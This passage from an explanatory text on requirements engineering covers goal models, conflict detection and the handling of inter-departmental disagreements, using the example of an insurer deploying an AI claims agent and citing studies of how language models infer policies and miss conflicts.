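Knowing the bank's policy generally did not make the models rely more on attributes that anti-discrimination law protects. The bank's fitted policy gave a relative weight of 0.16 to an attribute combining marital status and sex, and 0.13 to being a foreign worker. Housing, an ordinary financial cue, also got 0.16. Once the models knew the policy, they relied more on the length of the loan and on the applicant's checking account, whose average weight rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But their weight on marital status and sex hardly changed, and four of the five models relied less on foreign-worker status.

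The models may have resisted because their training discourages discrimination. Or they may be bad at adopting any unfamiliar policy, or bad at this task in particular. Weller and Barkett say they can't yet tell which. The models' explanations of their decisions don't help much. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status highly important in 57 percent of cases, which did not match the weights fitted to its decisions.

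The statistician Ulrike Grömping, who published a corrected version of the data in 2019, says the labels record whether borrowers kept to their loan contracts. If she is right, the fitted weights show which borrowers had trouble repaying rather than what loan officers considered. The insurer's agent could make a similar mistake by treating every claim marked "closed without payment" as a rejection, since some customers withdraw their claims.

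Even an accurate record of a bank's decisions would not settle what the bank wants now. Weller and Barkett write that a model could follow the organization's past practice, its stated ethical commitments, or current regulation. A bank whose officers once held foreign workers' status against them may have since committed to equal treatment, which the law may also require. A model that copied the officers exactly would get a similarity score of 1, but its decisions might be illegal. The score measures how closely a model follows past practice, so people still have to decide whether past practice is the right thing to follow.

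### Paying customers without receipts

Suppose the insurer's agent finds 700 past claims without a receipt. Under the written rule, handlers should have rejected all of them. Customers of ten years or more made 300 of the claims, and handlers paid 270, or 90 percent. Newer customers made the other 400, and handlers paid 60, or 15 percent.

The agent has found a pattern but doesn't yet know the reason for it. Long-standing customers might claim smaller amounts, for example, and handlers might be responding to the amount. The agent can check this by comparing claims of similar size. It can't check anything the files leave out, such as how a customer sounded on the phone.

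If the pattern survives these checks, different explanations could still account for the same payments, and each would lead to a different rule. Handlers may be rewarding loyalty, which Service would probably like to continue. They may be treating a long record without suspicious claims as evidence of honesty, in which case the record matters rather than the ten years. Or they may be avoiding arguments with the customers most likely to complain to a manager.

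The agent should therefore ask the handlers about the pattern: "When customers of ten years or more claimed without a receipt, your team paid nine out of ten claims. What do you look for in these cases?" The agent is asking a version of Easterbrook's question "Do you assume X?", with the X taken from past decisions. Asking about the whole team also makes it easier for a handler to answer without confessing to anything.

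If the handlers confirm the habit, the insurer still has to decide whether to keep it. Fraud Control, which decides what counts as proof of purchase, may not know about it. The habit may also be unfair to people who could not have been customers for ten years, such as young adults and recent immigrants. An agent that added it to the new rules would turn the handlers' discretion into company policy without anyone's approval.

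### The cost to the people being watched

Records of people's work can reveal far more than how they handle claims. For a dementia project, Sutcliffe and colleagues built software that recorded volunteers' keystrokes, mouse actions and emails to look for signs of mental decline. The experts they consulted thought these signs could include opening several wrong folders in a row and using a smaller vocabulary in emails. When they published, they had recorded 33 people and were still analyzing the data, so they did not yet know whether the method worked. But the insurer's agent might read similar records, and an employer could try to draw similar conclusions from them.

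The volunteers had agreed to take part in medical research that might help them. Claims handlers are in a weaker position because they depend on the insurer for their jobs, and the insurer might use the agent's findings to discipline or replace them. Hughes and colleagues had discussed such conflicts of interest in the air traffic control project.

The insurer can reduce the harm by giving the agent only the data it needs. To find the habit with receipts, the agent needs past claims and decisions, but not keystrokes, private messages or handlers' names. The agent can report patterns for a whole office, although in an office of three people this may do little to hide individual handlers' behavior. The insurer should also tell the handlers what the agent reads and who sees the results. Some may then follow the written rule more strictly or discuss difficult claims only in person, so the agent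 would learn less about how they normally work.

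## How do goal models link requests to reasons and reveal conflicts?

The insurer's agent has now collected rules from the manual, common practices from the claims files and wishes from every department. Its notes include both "attach a receipt" and "keep fraud down" but don't connect them. A goal model is a graph that links high-level goals to the lower-level goals and tasks that serve them. The agent can use one to see what a request is for, what else would serve the same purpose, and when two reasonable requests conflict.

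### Asking why and asking how

In the early 1990s, van Lamsweerde and his colleagues began developing a goal-modeling method called KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied." *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey of such methods, suggests two ways to find a first set of goals. Analysts can search documents and transcripts for phrases like "in order to," and they can restate complaints as goals, so that "customers wait too long to be paid" becomes the goal of paying customers sooner. They then ask "why?" about each goal to find the higher goal it serves, and "how?" to find lower goals that would achieve it.

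Asking why a goal exists can also reveal a missing goal. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area had the goal that trains never enter a closed gate. This goal was meant to keep trains from running onto a switch in the wrong position. It does so only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position, so the system needs a second goal that the gate be closed at those times.

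Suppose a claims handler tells the insurer's agent that customers must attach a receipt. When the agent asks why, she says that the insurer shouldn't pay for things customers never owned. A receipt doesn't guarantee this, since a customer could use the same one for two claims. Asking how else the insurer could check ownership produces an alternative:

- The insurer pays only for things its customers owned.
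  - Either the receipt is genuine and nobody has used it for another claim,
  - or a bank statement shows the payment and the shop confirms what it sold.

Each of the two lower lines is an AND-refinement, meaning achieving both its parts is enough to achieve the top goal. The choice between the lines is an OR-refinement, because either line is enough.

The graph helps the agent work out what the departments disagree about. If Service and Fraud Control both accept the goal at the top, they disagree only about whether bank statements achieve it, and the insurer can test this by checking a sample of claims with the shops. But Service may reject the goal itself because it would rather pay a few false claims than question honest customers, and checking a sample won't settle that disagreement.

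An agent can also use a finished graph to check whether the insurer's rules are complete and relevant. The rules are complete if, given the facts about the world, they achieve every goal in the graph. A rule is relevant if at least one goal depends on it. The relevance check can mislead the agent, because a rule that stakeholders bargained for, such as showing Fraud Control every claim above 300 euros, may matter even if it serves no goal in the graph.

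### Where refinement stops

In KAOS, the analyst stops asking "how?" about a goal when a single agent can take responsibility for it. An agent is any person, device or program that can act. The agent responsible must be able to observe and control whatever the goal requires it to.

*From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (Van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) applies this rule to a nuclear power plant. The plant's software should turn on the safety injection system when the cooling water's pressure is low, except while the plant is starting up or cooling down normally. The software can measure the pressure, but it can't detect whether the plant is starting up. One solution is for an operator to press a "block" button when the plant enters one of these phases and a "reset" button when it leaves. The software then has a goal it can achieve, because the goal depends only on the pressure and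 the buttons.

The software can't make the operator press a button, so the operator's part remains an assumption. Analysts using KAOS therefore look for obstacles, which are possible circumstances that would prevent a goal from being achieved. For example, the operator might press "block" at the wrong time or forget to press "reset."

The insurer has a similar problem with the goal of paying no flagged claim before Fraud Control clears it. The payment software can hold a payment, but it can't identify the flagged claims if Fraud Control keeps its flags in a private spreadsheet. So the goal needs two parts: Fraud Control enters every flag in the claims system, and the software holds payment on flagged claims. An obvious obstacle is that Fraud Control may forget to enter a flag on a busy day.

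### Who depends on whom

KAOS describes what a system as a whole should achieve. *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* (Yu, 1997) criticizes most goal-based methods of the time, including KAOS, for taking this global view. In an organization, goals belong to people who have their own interests and reveal only some of them. Yu's alternative, i* (the name refers to "distributed intentionality"), maps who relies on whom and for what.

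Yu's main example is software that schedules meetings. He recommends asking, before writing detailed requirements, why anyone wants the software, whose interests it serves, and whether important participants get special treatment. The answers go into a graph with four types of dependency. The table shows an example of each and a counterpart at the insurer.

| Type of dependency | Scheduling a meeting | Paying small claims |
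|---|---|---|
| Goal: the other party chooses how to achieve it | The organizer needs participants to attend | Service needs the AI agent to settle claims |
| Task: the other party must follow a set procedure | The software needs the organizer to enter a range of dates | The AI agent needs Fraud Control to enter flags in a set format |
| Resource: the other party only has to supply something | The organizer needs participants' agreement to a date | The AI agent needs the customer's receipt |
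| Softgoal: the party in need judges what is good enough | The organizer needs assurance that important participants will come | Fraud Control needs the AI agent to check claims thoroughly |

Anyone who depends on another party is vulnerable if that party fails to deliver. With the software, the organizer no longer has to collect everyone's available dates but becomes vulnerable to the software's failures. Participants now have to enter their dates in a particular format, which they may like less than answering a colleague.

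A new system may therefore benefit some people while exposing others to risk. At the insurer, Service would gain most from an AI agent that pays claims quickly, while Fraud Control would become vulnerable to the agent's mistakes with flagged claims. Drawing the dependencies would show this before the insurer started using the agent.

In Yu's example, the organizer does not delegate the job of making sure that important participants come. The software can ask them to accept a date, but it has no stake in whether they attend. The organizer does, and so must judge whether an automatic confirmation is enough or a phone call is necessary. The insurer's agent could similarly record that the head of Fraud Control agrees to the new rules, but the directors relying on that agreement would have to judge whether it will hold after the first expensive fraud.

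Yu's models are deliberately incomplete. They contain only concerns that people have voiced, and they have no definitive top-level goal, because someone can always ask "why?" again. The stakeholders decide when they have explored the issues enough. Yu therefore proposes using i* early in a project and a different kind of model later, once the main decisions are made and developers need precise requirements. That division would suit the insurer, although when Yu wrote, i* had received only preliminary assessments in a real setting.

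### Goals without a sharp test

"Thorough" and "convenient" describe softgoals, which have no sharp test of success and can only be met well enough. Goal models record whether an option helps or hurts each softgoal. The insurer's options for checking ownership might look like this:

| Option | Convenient for customers | Hard to cheat | Cheap to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only receipts | − | + | + |
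| Also accept bank statements | + | − | + |
| Have handlers phone the shop | + | + | − |

If the agent counted the signs, the result would be a three-way tie. Weighting the columns would break the tie, but each column matters most to a different department, so choosing the weights would again mean choosing which department wins.

Van Lamsweerde wrote in 2001 that choosing between alternatives was largely an open problem. One procedure he describes passes the effects of each option up through the graph. If some effects support a higher goal and others undermine it, the procedure labels the goal "conflicting," and in some unclear cases a person judges. The agent could similarly report that phoning shops would please customers but cost more, without combining the two effects into a single score.

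Whether an option is good enough can also depend on whose softgoals count. In Yu's example, participants may be happy with the old way of arranging meetings while the organizer finds it too slow.

### Goals that collide only sometimes

Goals that can usually be achieved together may be impossible to achieve together in some circumstances. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) calls this weaker form of conflict "divergence" and the circumstances that cause it a "boundary condition".

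Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, give the formal definition. Let $E$ again be the domain knowledge. The goals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ diverge if there is a boundary condition $B$ that meets three conditions:

$$\{E, B, G_1, \dots, G_n\} \models \text{false}$$

$$\{E, B, \textstyle\bigwedge_{j \neq i} G_j\} \not\models \text{false} \quad \text{for each } i$$

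$$B \neq \neg(G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G_n)$$

- Logical inconsistency: if $B$ occurs, the goals and the domain knowledge contradict each other.
- Minimality: dropping any one of the goals removes the contradiction. This ensures that every goal on the list contributes to the conflict and that $B$ can actually occur.
- Non-triviality: $B$ says more than "these goals are not all achieved." Without this condition, almost any set of goals would count as divergent, because goals always contradict the statement that they fail.

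Their example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump should be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. Let $h$ mean that the water is high, $m$ that methane is present and $p$ that the pump is on. The goals are

$$G_1 = \Box(h \rightarrow \bigcirc p), \qquad G_2 = \Box(m \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg p)$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next moment." The boundary condition is $\Diamond(h \wedge m)$, which means that at some moment the water is high and methane is present.

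If the water is high while methane is present, the pump must be both on and off at the next moment, so the goals are inconsistent. This condition is minimal because the pump could run without the methane goal, or stay off without the water goal. It is also non-trivial because the goals can fail in other ways, such as when a broken pump stays off during high water in a mine without methane.

### Fast payment and fraud checks

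Suppose Service used to ask for payment within two days but now wants the insurer to pay every claim under 500 euros within one day. Fraud Control wants the insurer to hold every flagged claim until it is cleared. The claims system flags suspicious claims as soon as they arrive, and clearing one takes three days. The boundary condition is that a claim under 500 euros gets flagged.

Let $t$ be the number of days between the arrival of such a claim and its payment, and $c$ the number of days between its arrival and its clearance. Then

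$$G_1:\ t \le 1, \qquad G_2:\ t \ge c, \qquad E:\ c = 3$$

The three conditions hold:

- The goals are inconsistent, because the insurer would have to pay within one day and also wait at least three.
- The condition is minimal. Without Service's goal, the insurer could pay on the third day, and without Fraud Control's goal it could pay on the first.
- The condition is non-trivial, because the goals can fail without it. If the payment software broke down for two days, the insurer would pay unflagged claims late too.

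The two goals conflict because clearance takes three days, but neither department's wish includes that fact. Both goals would be achievable if clearance took half a day. An agent that compared only the wishes would have no reason to expect a conflict, so it has to learn the clearance time from Fraud Control or from past claims.

An agent can look for such problems without formal logic. In *Requirements Interaction Management*, Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov suggest working backward from two requirements by asking what condition would make them conflict and how likely that condition is. If it is very unlikely, the analysis can wait. But if the insurer receives 50,000 small claims a year and flags 4 percent of them, the condition occurs 2,000 times a year and needs attention now.

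### Ways to resolve a divergence

The tactics van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed either add new goals or change existing goals and the objects they refer to. Van Lamsweerde's survey lists similar tactics for obstacles, including replacing a goal and giving the job to a different agent. The table applies both sets of tactics to the insurer.

| Tactic | New rule | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the boundary condition | Never flag claims under 500 euros | Dishonest customers learn to claim 499 euros |
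| Weaken a goal | Pay unflagged small claims within a day | Flagged claims have no deadline |
| Restore a goal later | Pay flagged claims within a day of clearance | Honest customers may wait four days |
| Change the objects | Promise one-day payment for luggage and bumpers, and flag only phone claims | Fraud may move to luggage |
| Replace a goal | Tell every customer within a day when to expect a decision | Service gives up its promise of one-day payment |
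| Change who does the job | Hire a firm that clears claims within hours | Finance has to pay for it |

Weakening is the easiest tactic to automate, because the boundary condition supplies the exception. The nuclear plant originally had one goal of starting safety injection whenever the water pressure was low and another of never starting it during normal start-up or cool-down. These goals diverge when the pressure is low during either phase, so Van Lamsweerde and Letier weakened the first goal by adding an exception for those phases.

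They could have written an exception to the second goal instead, since the logic allowed either. Choosing between them requires knowing the plant, such as whether low pressure is normal during start-up. At the insurer, the agent could likewise weaken Fraud Control's goal by allowing immediate payment of flagged claims under 100 euros. Fraud Control decides what counts as proof of purchase and Service sets deadlines, but a flagged small claim concerns both. The agent can draft both exceptions, but the departments have to negotiate or ask someone senior to choose. They could also keep the disagreement on record for now.

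Tactics can work together. An exception for flagged claims would be fairer with a deadline attached, which combines weakening with restoration.

Replacing a goal takes more work because the agent first has to ask why Service wants payment within a day. A quick message might satisfy most customers if they mainly dislike hearing nothing for several days, but it won't help if they need the money to replace a broken phone.

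### Finding boundary conditions automatically

Software can find boundary conditions if someone writes the goals in temporal logic, the notation used for the mine pump. The 1998 method did this by comparing goals with a fixed set of patterns. Degiovanni and colleagues developed a more general method based on satisfiability checking, which tests whether any course of events would make all the formulas in a set true.

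Their program builds a graph of all the ways in which the goals can hold together. Any situation missing from the graph must break at least one goal, so it is a candidate for a boundary condition. For the mine pump, leaving out the one-step delay for simplicity, three combinations remain possible:

- There is no methane and the water is not high.
- There is no methane and the pump is on.
- The pump is off and the water is not high.

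High water together with methane fits none of these, so it is a candidate. High water with the pump off doesn't fit either, but it breaks the water goal on its own, without any conflict between goals. The program therefore has to check its candidates for minimality. A test that checked only whether the goals could ever hold together would find no problem, because they can in a mine without methane.

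*Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) continued this line of research, also with goals in temporal logic. The formal notation is the main barrier to using such tools at the insurer. Van Lamsweerde notes that it allows more powerful analysis but takes more effort and is harder for non-experts to use. KAOS makes the notation optional, and analysts typically reserve it for critical parts of a system.

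A language model could draft the formulas, but one mistake could hide a conflict. For example, if it translated "pay within a day" as "pay eventually," the insurer's divergence would disappear, because the insurer could satisfy both formulas by paying flagged claims after clearance. Before relying on a result, the agent should translate each formula back into plain language and ask the department that stated the goal whether the translation matches it.

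### Goal models written by language models

*Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could build goal models from 34 interviews in which students asked other students about apps they used. GPT-4o extracted goals from a few turns of conversation at a time and repeated this ten times, because it missed different goals on each attempt. A program then grouped similar goals and picked one from each group at random. GPT-4o linked the chosen goals and added two or three higher-level goals to connect them.

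The researchers report that GPT-4o found 62.0 percent of the goals that the human interviewers had listed, but their own counts imply 69 percent. GPT-4o matched 173 of the interviewers' 249 goals, missed the other 76 and found 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. The 173 matches are 62.0 percent of the 279 goals that either GPT-4o or the interviewers found.

GPT-4o rarely invented goals. The researchers found it 98.7 percent accurate at tracing goals to the transcript, with two errors. In one, an interviewee liked an app's personalized playlists, and GPT-4o recorded the goal "Express appreciation for personalized playlists." The interviewers made similar mistakes. One listed searching for songs by title as a goal, though the interviewee had talked about searching by mood and keywords.

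Linking the goals was harder. GPT-4o classified 72.2 percent of 550 pairs of goals correctly. Of the 300 pairs it linked, 73 should not have been linked, and of the 250 it left unlinked, 80 should have been. The task is hard partly because people disagree about what counts as a refinement. When the two researchers first judged 50 pairs separately, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 after they wrote down four rules, and one researcher then judged the remaining pairs.

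In 2026, Singhal and colleagues used the same method with a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, to compare their 43 interviews. One of them checked 15 of the resulting goal models and found 82 percent of the refinements accurate. This is probably an improvement, although the two studies used different interviews and only one person checked the second study's results. Stronger models may do better.

Even 82 percent is too low for an agent to trust the reasons in its own graph. If errors in the links were independent, a chain of three from "attach a receipt" up to one of the insurer's main goals would be entirely correct only 55 percent of the time. The agent could check each link by asking a handler a question that takes a few seconds to answer, such as "You ask for receipts so that you don't pay for things customers never owned. Is that right?"

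The number of goals in a generated graph is weak evidence of how well the model understood them. Singhal and colleagues' graphs averaged 48 goals for interviewers with AI help and 39 for trained interviewers without it, but the interviews with AI help were much longer and produced fewer goals per turn of conversation.

Each graph in these studies came from an interview with one person. In one of Sharfuddin and Breaux's interviews, the program grouped "Push code to version control" with "Edit text-based files," so randomly choosing one would have lost the other. If an agent combined interviews at the insurer and similarly grouped Service's "check claims quickly" with Fraud Control's "check claims carefully," the random choice would delete one side of the dispute. An agent that combines interviews should record who stated each goal and ask both departments before merging their goals.

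### Were goal models made for a different kind of software?

In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) argue that KAOS, i* and similar methods don't fit agents built on language models. (This is Bo Yu of Tencent, not the creator of i*.) They give three reasons. The older methods assume that software behaves consistently, but language models are probabilistic. Those methods also treat obstacles as exceptions, although agents mainly need to be told what they must not do. Finally, the methods produce specifications for code, while developers configure agents with prompts. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that prompts and tool descriptions shape these agents' behavior more than goal hierarchies do.

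This is a good reason not to paste a goal model into a prompt and assume the agent will follow it. But the insurer's goal model also describes what its departments want, which doesn't depend on the technology. One-day payment and three-day clearance would conflict even if clerks processed every claim by hand. *ArgRE* (2026), a system in which AI agents negotiate requirements, still uses KAOS to organize the accepted requirements and check them for consistency.

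KAOS has a standard type of goal for things a system must avoid, which also weakens the point about prohibitions. Analysts using KAOS also don't assume that everyone involved behaves consistently. They consider that the plant operator may press the wrong button, and look for ways to cope with that.

Yu and Zhao recommend adapting the older methods, and their own replacement has been tried only in a pilot at one bank. A simple adaptation would be to treat the AI agent like the plant operator, so that "the agent holds flagged claims" becomes an assumption that might fail. Even if the agent handled 99 percent of flagged claims correctly, it would pay 20 of the 2,000 too early each year. The insurer could prevent this by having its payment software refuse any flagged claim that Fraud Control has not cleared.

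## When should a disagreement be left open?

The insurer's goal model shows that Service and Fraud Control conflict when the claims system flags a small claim, because Service wants payment within one day and clearance takes three. If the agent pressed both departments for an answer now, they might not know enough to give a good one, since nobody has counted how many flagged claims are honest. If the question stays open, the agent has to keep both positions on record and make sure nobody relies on one of them by accident.

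### What a viewpoint contains

In the 1990s, Anthony Finkelstein, Bashar Nuseibeh, Steve Easterbrook and their colleagues developed the ViewPoints framework for this purpose. Like Easterbrook's 1991 proposal, it keeps the parties' descriptions separate, and each party can change its own without making it agree with the others. *Co-ordinating Distributed ViewPoints* (Easterbrook, Finkelstein and colleagues, 1994) divides a viewpoint into five parts, shown here with an example from the insurer.

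| Part | Content | Fraud Control's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The notation | Rules in plain language |
| Domain | The area it covers | Checks on claims under 500 euros |
| Specification | The description itself | "Hold every flagged claim until an investigator clears it" |
| Work plan | The steps for building and checking it | Interview the head, confirm with two investigators, compare with Service |
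| Work record | A history of those steps, with notes | "March 3: the head confirmed the rule" |

Each viewpoint also has an owner responsible for developing it. The owner is usually a person, but *A Framework for Expressing the Relationships Between Multiple Views in Requirements Specification* (Nuseibeh, Kramer and Finkelstein, 1994) allows for an "intelligent" tool in this role. At the insurer, the head of Fraud Control should own the department's viewpoint even if the agent writes it. Otherwise the agent could change the department's position by editing a file.

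In this framework, an inconsistency is a broken rule about how descriptions should relate. Some rules apply within one viewpoint, such as requiring every deadline in Service's viewpoint to specify the claims it covers. Others apply across two viewpoints, such as requiring Service's deadline to be no shorter than Fraud Control's clearance time. The owner decides when to run a check, and passing it shows only that the rule holds at that moment.

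Breaking a rule doesn't stop anyone's work. *Computer-Aided Inconsistency Management in Software Development* (Nuseibeh, 1995) describes adding a second set of rules for handling inconsistencies, such as by asking the user. The insurer might add a rule that when a deadline is shorter than the clearance time, the agent marks both entries as disputed and tells both owners.

Comparing viewpoints two at a time can miss a conflict. Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo show this with a small logical example in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*. Suppose an insurer's Service department wants flagged claims cleared within a day, Fraud Control wants two investigators to review each one, and Finance wants no new staff. Any two of these may be compatible. With more staff, two investigators could review every flagged claim within a day. Without more staff, the insurer could use one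 investigator or take longer. But it may be unable to satisfy all three departments, so the agent also has to check their requests together.

### From a broken rule to a decision to wait

Easterbrook and Nuseibeh (1996), in *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management*, follow two fictional analysts who are describing a telephone. Anne draws the states a phone goes through when its user makes a call, and Bob draws the states for receiving one. Because both diagrams describe the same device, they have to obey this rule:

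$$T_A(x,y) \wedge S_B(x) \wedge S_B(y) \rightarrow T_B(x,y)$$

Here $T_A(x,y)$ means that Anne's diagram has a step from state $x$ to state $y$, and $S_B(x)$ means that Bob's diagram includes state $x$. If Bob includes both states, he must also include Anne's step between them.

In Anne's diagram, hanging up takes the phone from "connected" to "idle." Bob's diagram has both states but not that step, so the check fails. The software enters the missing step in Anne's work record, normally notifies Bob's viewpoint, and offers 13 actions, such as renaming a state or copying the step across.

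The failed check shows that Bob, unlike Anne, had assumed the line stays connected when the person who received the call hangs up, as it did in many telephone systems. The analysts could split "connected" into two states, one for the caller and one for the receiver, but they can't agree on this, so they put off the decision. The inconsistency stays on a list, and the software checks whether later changes affect it.

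Bob then changes his diagram to satisfy a different rule and accidentally adds the missing step. This removes the first inconsistency but contradicts his own assumption, which he doesn't notice until he adds call forwarding. When he corrects the mistake, the software warns him that he may have brought back the first inconsistency. He now sees that the only solution he'll accept is to give his "connected" state a different name from Anne's, the idea they couldn't agree on at first.

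Delay is one of five responses to an inconsistency that Easterbrook and Nuseibeh list. Developers can also resolve the inconsistency immediately, or ignore it if it does little harm. They can circumvent it by changing or suspending the rule, for example because the case is a legitimate exception. Finally, they can ameliorate it, improving the situation without removing the inconsistency. The insurer could do this by cutting clearance from three days to two.

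### Why not settle it at once?

Forcing an early agreement can hide one party's view, as Easterbrook warned in 1991. It can also commit people to a design before they understand the problem.

Easterbrook and Nuseibeh add that an inconsistency often points to something nobody has asked about. In one of their examples, an operating system was required to finish every command within two seconds. Designers spent days trying to speed up an operation that needed a lot of disk access before the analyst explained that the system only had to display a message telling the user how long it would take. If the designers had negotiated a longer limit, they might never have learned that users wanted quick feedback. Service's demand for payment within a day could also reflect a need that nobody has asked about.

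Nuseibeh and colleagues support their case with studies of NASA software projects. In a specification of about 300 pages for the International Space Station, a flowchart no longer matched the text it illustrated. A typical review of such a document raised several hundred issues, and fixing them all would have cost too much. The developers added a note that the text took precedence over the flowchart and left the inconsistency in place permanently. The flowchart remained useful as an overview.

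Another case involved a space probe with a backup processor. After a critical sequence of operations, the main processor waited three seconds before treating the sequence as complete. If a fault occurred in those seconds, the main processor would repeat the last part of the sequence, but the backup would already have suspended itself. This wouldn't matter if every sequence ended with a pause, but nobody had written the sequences yet. The researchers therefore recommended waiting until the sequences were written, and recorded the need to reassess the risk.

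The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, without anyone rechecking an inconsistency that engineers had chosen to tolerate. Ariane 4 had a safety requirement that the software handle all exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), but engineers had turned off some of this handling to save memory and time. They had correctly concluded that one such error, a number too large for the software to store, could not occur on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 flew a different path, where the error did occur, and the rocket was lost. The original decision to tolerate the inconsistency was sound, but it depended on a fact that later changed.

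The NASA work also suggests that an agent should be careful about how it reports an inconsistency. Developers often said an inconsistency didn't matter or that they had already fixed it, and they became especially defensive in formal reviews. The insurer's agent might get a more useful answer by showing the inconsistency to both department heads before it appears in a report to the directors.

### What waiting costs

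While a question is open, people may keep working on incompatible assumptions. An inconsistent specification contains two versions, and someone who reads only part of it may not realize there is another. Service could print leaflets that promise payment within a day while Fraud Control plans its staffing around three days. Each would then have spent money on its own version and have more reason to defend it.

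Open questions also accumulate. In another example from Easterbrook and colleagues, two analysts notice the same missing item and add it under different names, and one of them also renames something else. Comparing the finished diagrams doesn't show which names refer to the same item, though a record of the analysts' work can help. The researchers suggest resolving a few inconsistencies at a time.

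There is little evidence that separate viewpoints are worth this effort. *Do Viewpoints Lead to Better Conceptual Models?* (2005) noted that nobody had yet tested the theory empirically, and its own study was only an exploratory case study. Menzies and Waugh, in *On the practicality of viewpoint-based requirements engineering*, compared the value of different viewpoints across a range of models and found no significant difference. Recording who wants what at the insurer is easier to justify than the full framework, because the insurer will need that information whenever it decides.

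### When is delay safe?

The NASA and Ariane cases suggest four questions to ask before leaving a disagreement open:

1. Does everyone who might rely on the disputed point know that it is open?
2. Can work continue in the meantime without serious or irreversible harm?
3. Will waiting probably bring useful information, or would settling the matter cost more than living with it?
4. Has somebody recorded who will reconsider it, and what date or change of facts will prompt them to?

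If the answer to any of these is no, the company should either fix that gap or make a decision now.

Suppose the insurer wants to try a faster clearance process for eight weeks before choosing between the departments. The agent could record this in both viewpoints:

> This disagreement has been open since March 3. Service wants flagged claims paid within one day. Fraud Control wants them held until cleared, which takes three days. Both heads agree to wait for the results of the trial. Until then, the insurer holds flagged claims. The head of claims will review this on May 1, or earlier if the insurer flags more than 6 percent of small claims.

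This delay passes the test, but it favors Fraud Control, which gets its way while the question is open and so has a reason to keep it open. At about 2,000 flagged claims a year, some 300 customers will wait for clearance during the trial. The agent should point out both effects to whoever agrees to the delay.

The third question is harder to answer when the departments disagree about values, because better statistics may not change either department's position. Waiting would then mostly preserve the current rule.

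### Three records or one summary

An agent that has interviewed three departments will be tempted to write one summary, such as "The insurer wants to pay small claims quickly, after appropriate checks and at reasonable cost." All three heads would probably approve it, just as everyone approved of improved trash collection. Separate records would be more useful:

| Department | What it wants | Why | What remains unclear |
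|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Payment of all small claims within one day | Customers judge the company by speed | Whether a message within a day would be enough |
| Fraud Control | No payment of flagged claims before clearance | False claims are hard to recover once paid | Whether it would make an exception below 100 euros |
| Finance | An average processing cost of at most 10 euros | Staff hours are expensive | Whether it would pay for faster clearance |

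A reader of the summary couldn't tell that one-day payment conflicts with three-day clearance, who holds which position, or what to ask next. A summary that proposed payment in two days as a compromise would be even worse, because it would break both departments' rules for flagged claims, and a later reader might think somebody had asked for it.

### Where conflicts disappear

AI agents often drop conflicts between documents in this way. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 due-diligence tasks, in which agents read a company's files and report warning signs. The researchers planted 73 conflicts by changing a number, such as annual revenue, in some documents but not others. The agents got their ordinary instructions, with no hint about the changes.

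Three models did every task twice under each of three arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read the files and assign work to other agents. In the third, the lead agent could not read the files and had to rely on worker agents, each with its own share of them. The table shows the percentage of conflicts that remained after each stage.

| Arrangement | Agents read both numbers | Lead had both numbers | Report flagged the conflict |
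|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2 | 50.2 | 16.2 |
| Optional delegation | 62.8 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| Required delegation | 68.7 | 24.4 | 13.2 |

Required delegation found the most evidence but flagged the fewest conflicts. The biggest loss came when workers reported to the lead, because they passed on both numbers for only 35 percent of the pairs they had read between them. A worker who sees only one revenue figure has no reason to think it is important. When one worker had read both numbers, required delegation flagged 34 percent of the conflicts, and a single agent flagged 23 percent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, required delegation flagged 10 percent and a single agent flagged 19 percent.

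Even when the lead received both numbers, it often didn't flag the conflict. It flagged 72 percent of conflicts when one contributor had supplied both numbers, but only 17 percent when they came from different contributors, although the second figure is based on just 35 cases. The third arrangement also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the loss came from delegating the work, dividing up the files, or keeping the lead away from them.

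If an insurer sent one agent to each department and had a lead agent combine their summaries, its setup would closely resemble the arrangement that performed worst. The insurer could instead let the lead agent read the interviews and have the department agents report each department's exact limits, even when they seem unremarkable.

Zhang and colleagues tested only numbers, and a disagreement over values may be harder to detect. "Treat customers with trust" and "protect honest customers from fraud" don't explicitly contradict each other, and Nuseibeh notes that a difference in personal values may never show up as an inconsistency. On the other hand, a department head's complaint about another department is a much clearer signal than a changed number in a long file. We therefore can't use the detection rates to predict how often an agent would miss a disagreement over values, but they show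 that an agent can miss a disagreement even after hearing both sides.

### Memories with no single answer

An agent can notice a conflict and still handle it badly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a test built from 541 conflicts in the memories an assistant might keep about a user. (This is Lu Yang of Tsinghua University, not the Yang of Muses-Bench.) In some cases, the user's preference depends on a context that the request leaves out. In others, the user's habits keep changing, or different sources disagree. For example, a user asks which documents to gather for an equipment-damage claim. The memories include a written policy and a spoken exception to it, but nobody has verified that the person who made the exception had the authority to make it.

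Because there is no single right answer, other models scored the responses from 0 to 4 on each of five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking for missing information, and sticking to the memories. Even when given all the relevant memories, the best of five models scored below 15 out of 20. Every model was weakest at asking for missing information. When habits kept changing, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for recounting the history accurately but around 0.7 for asking about it.

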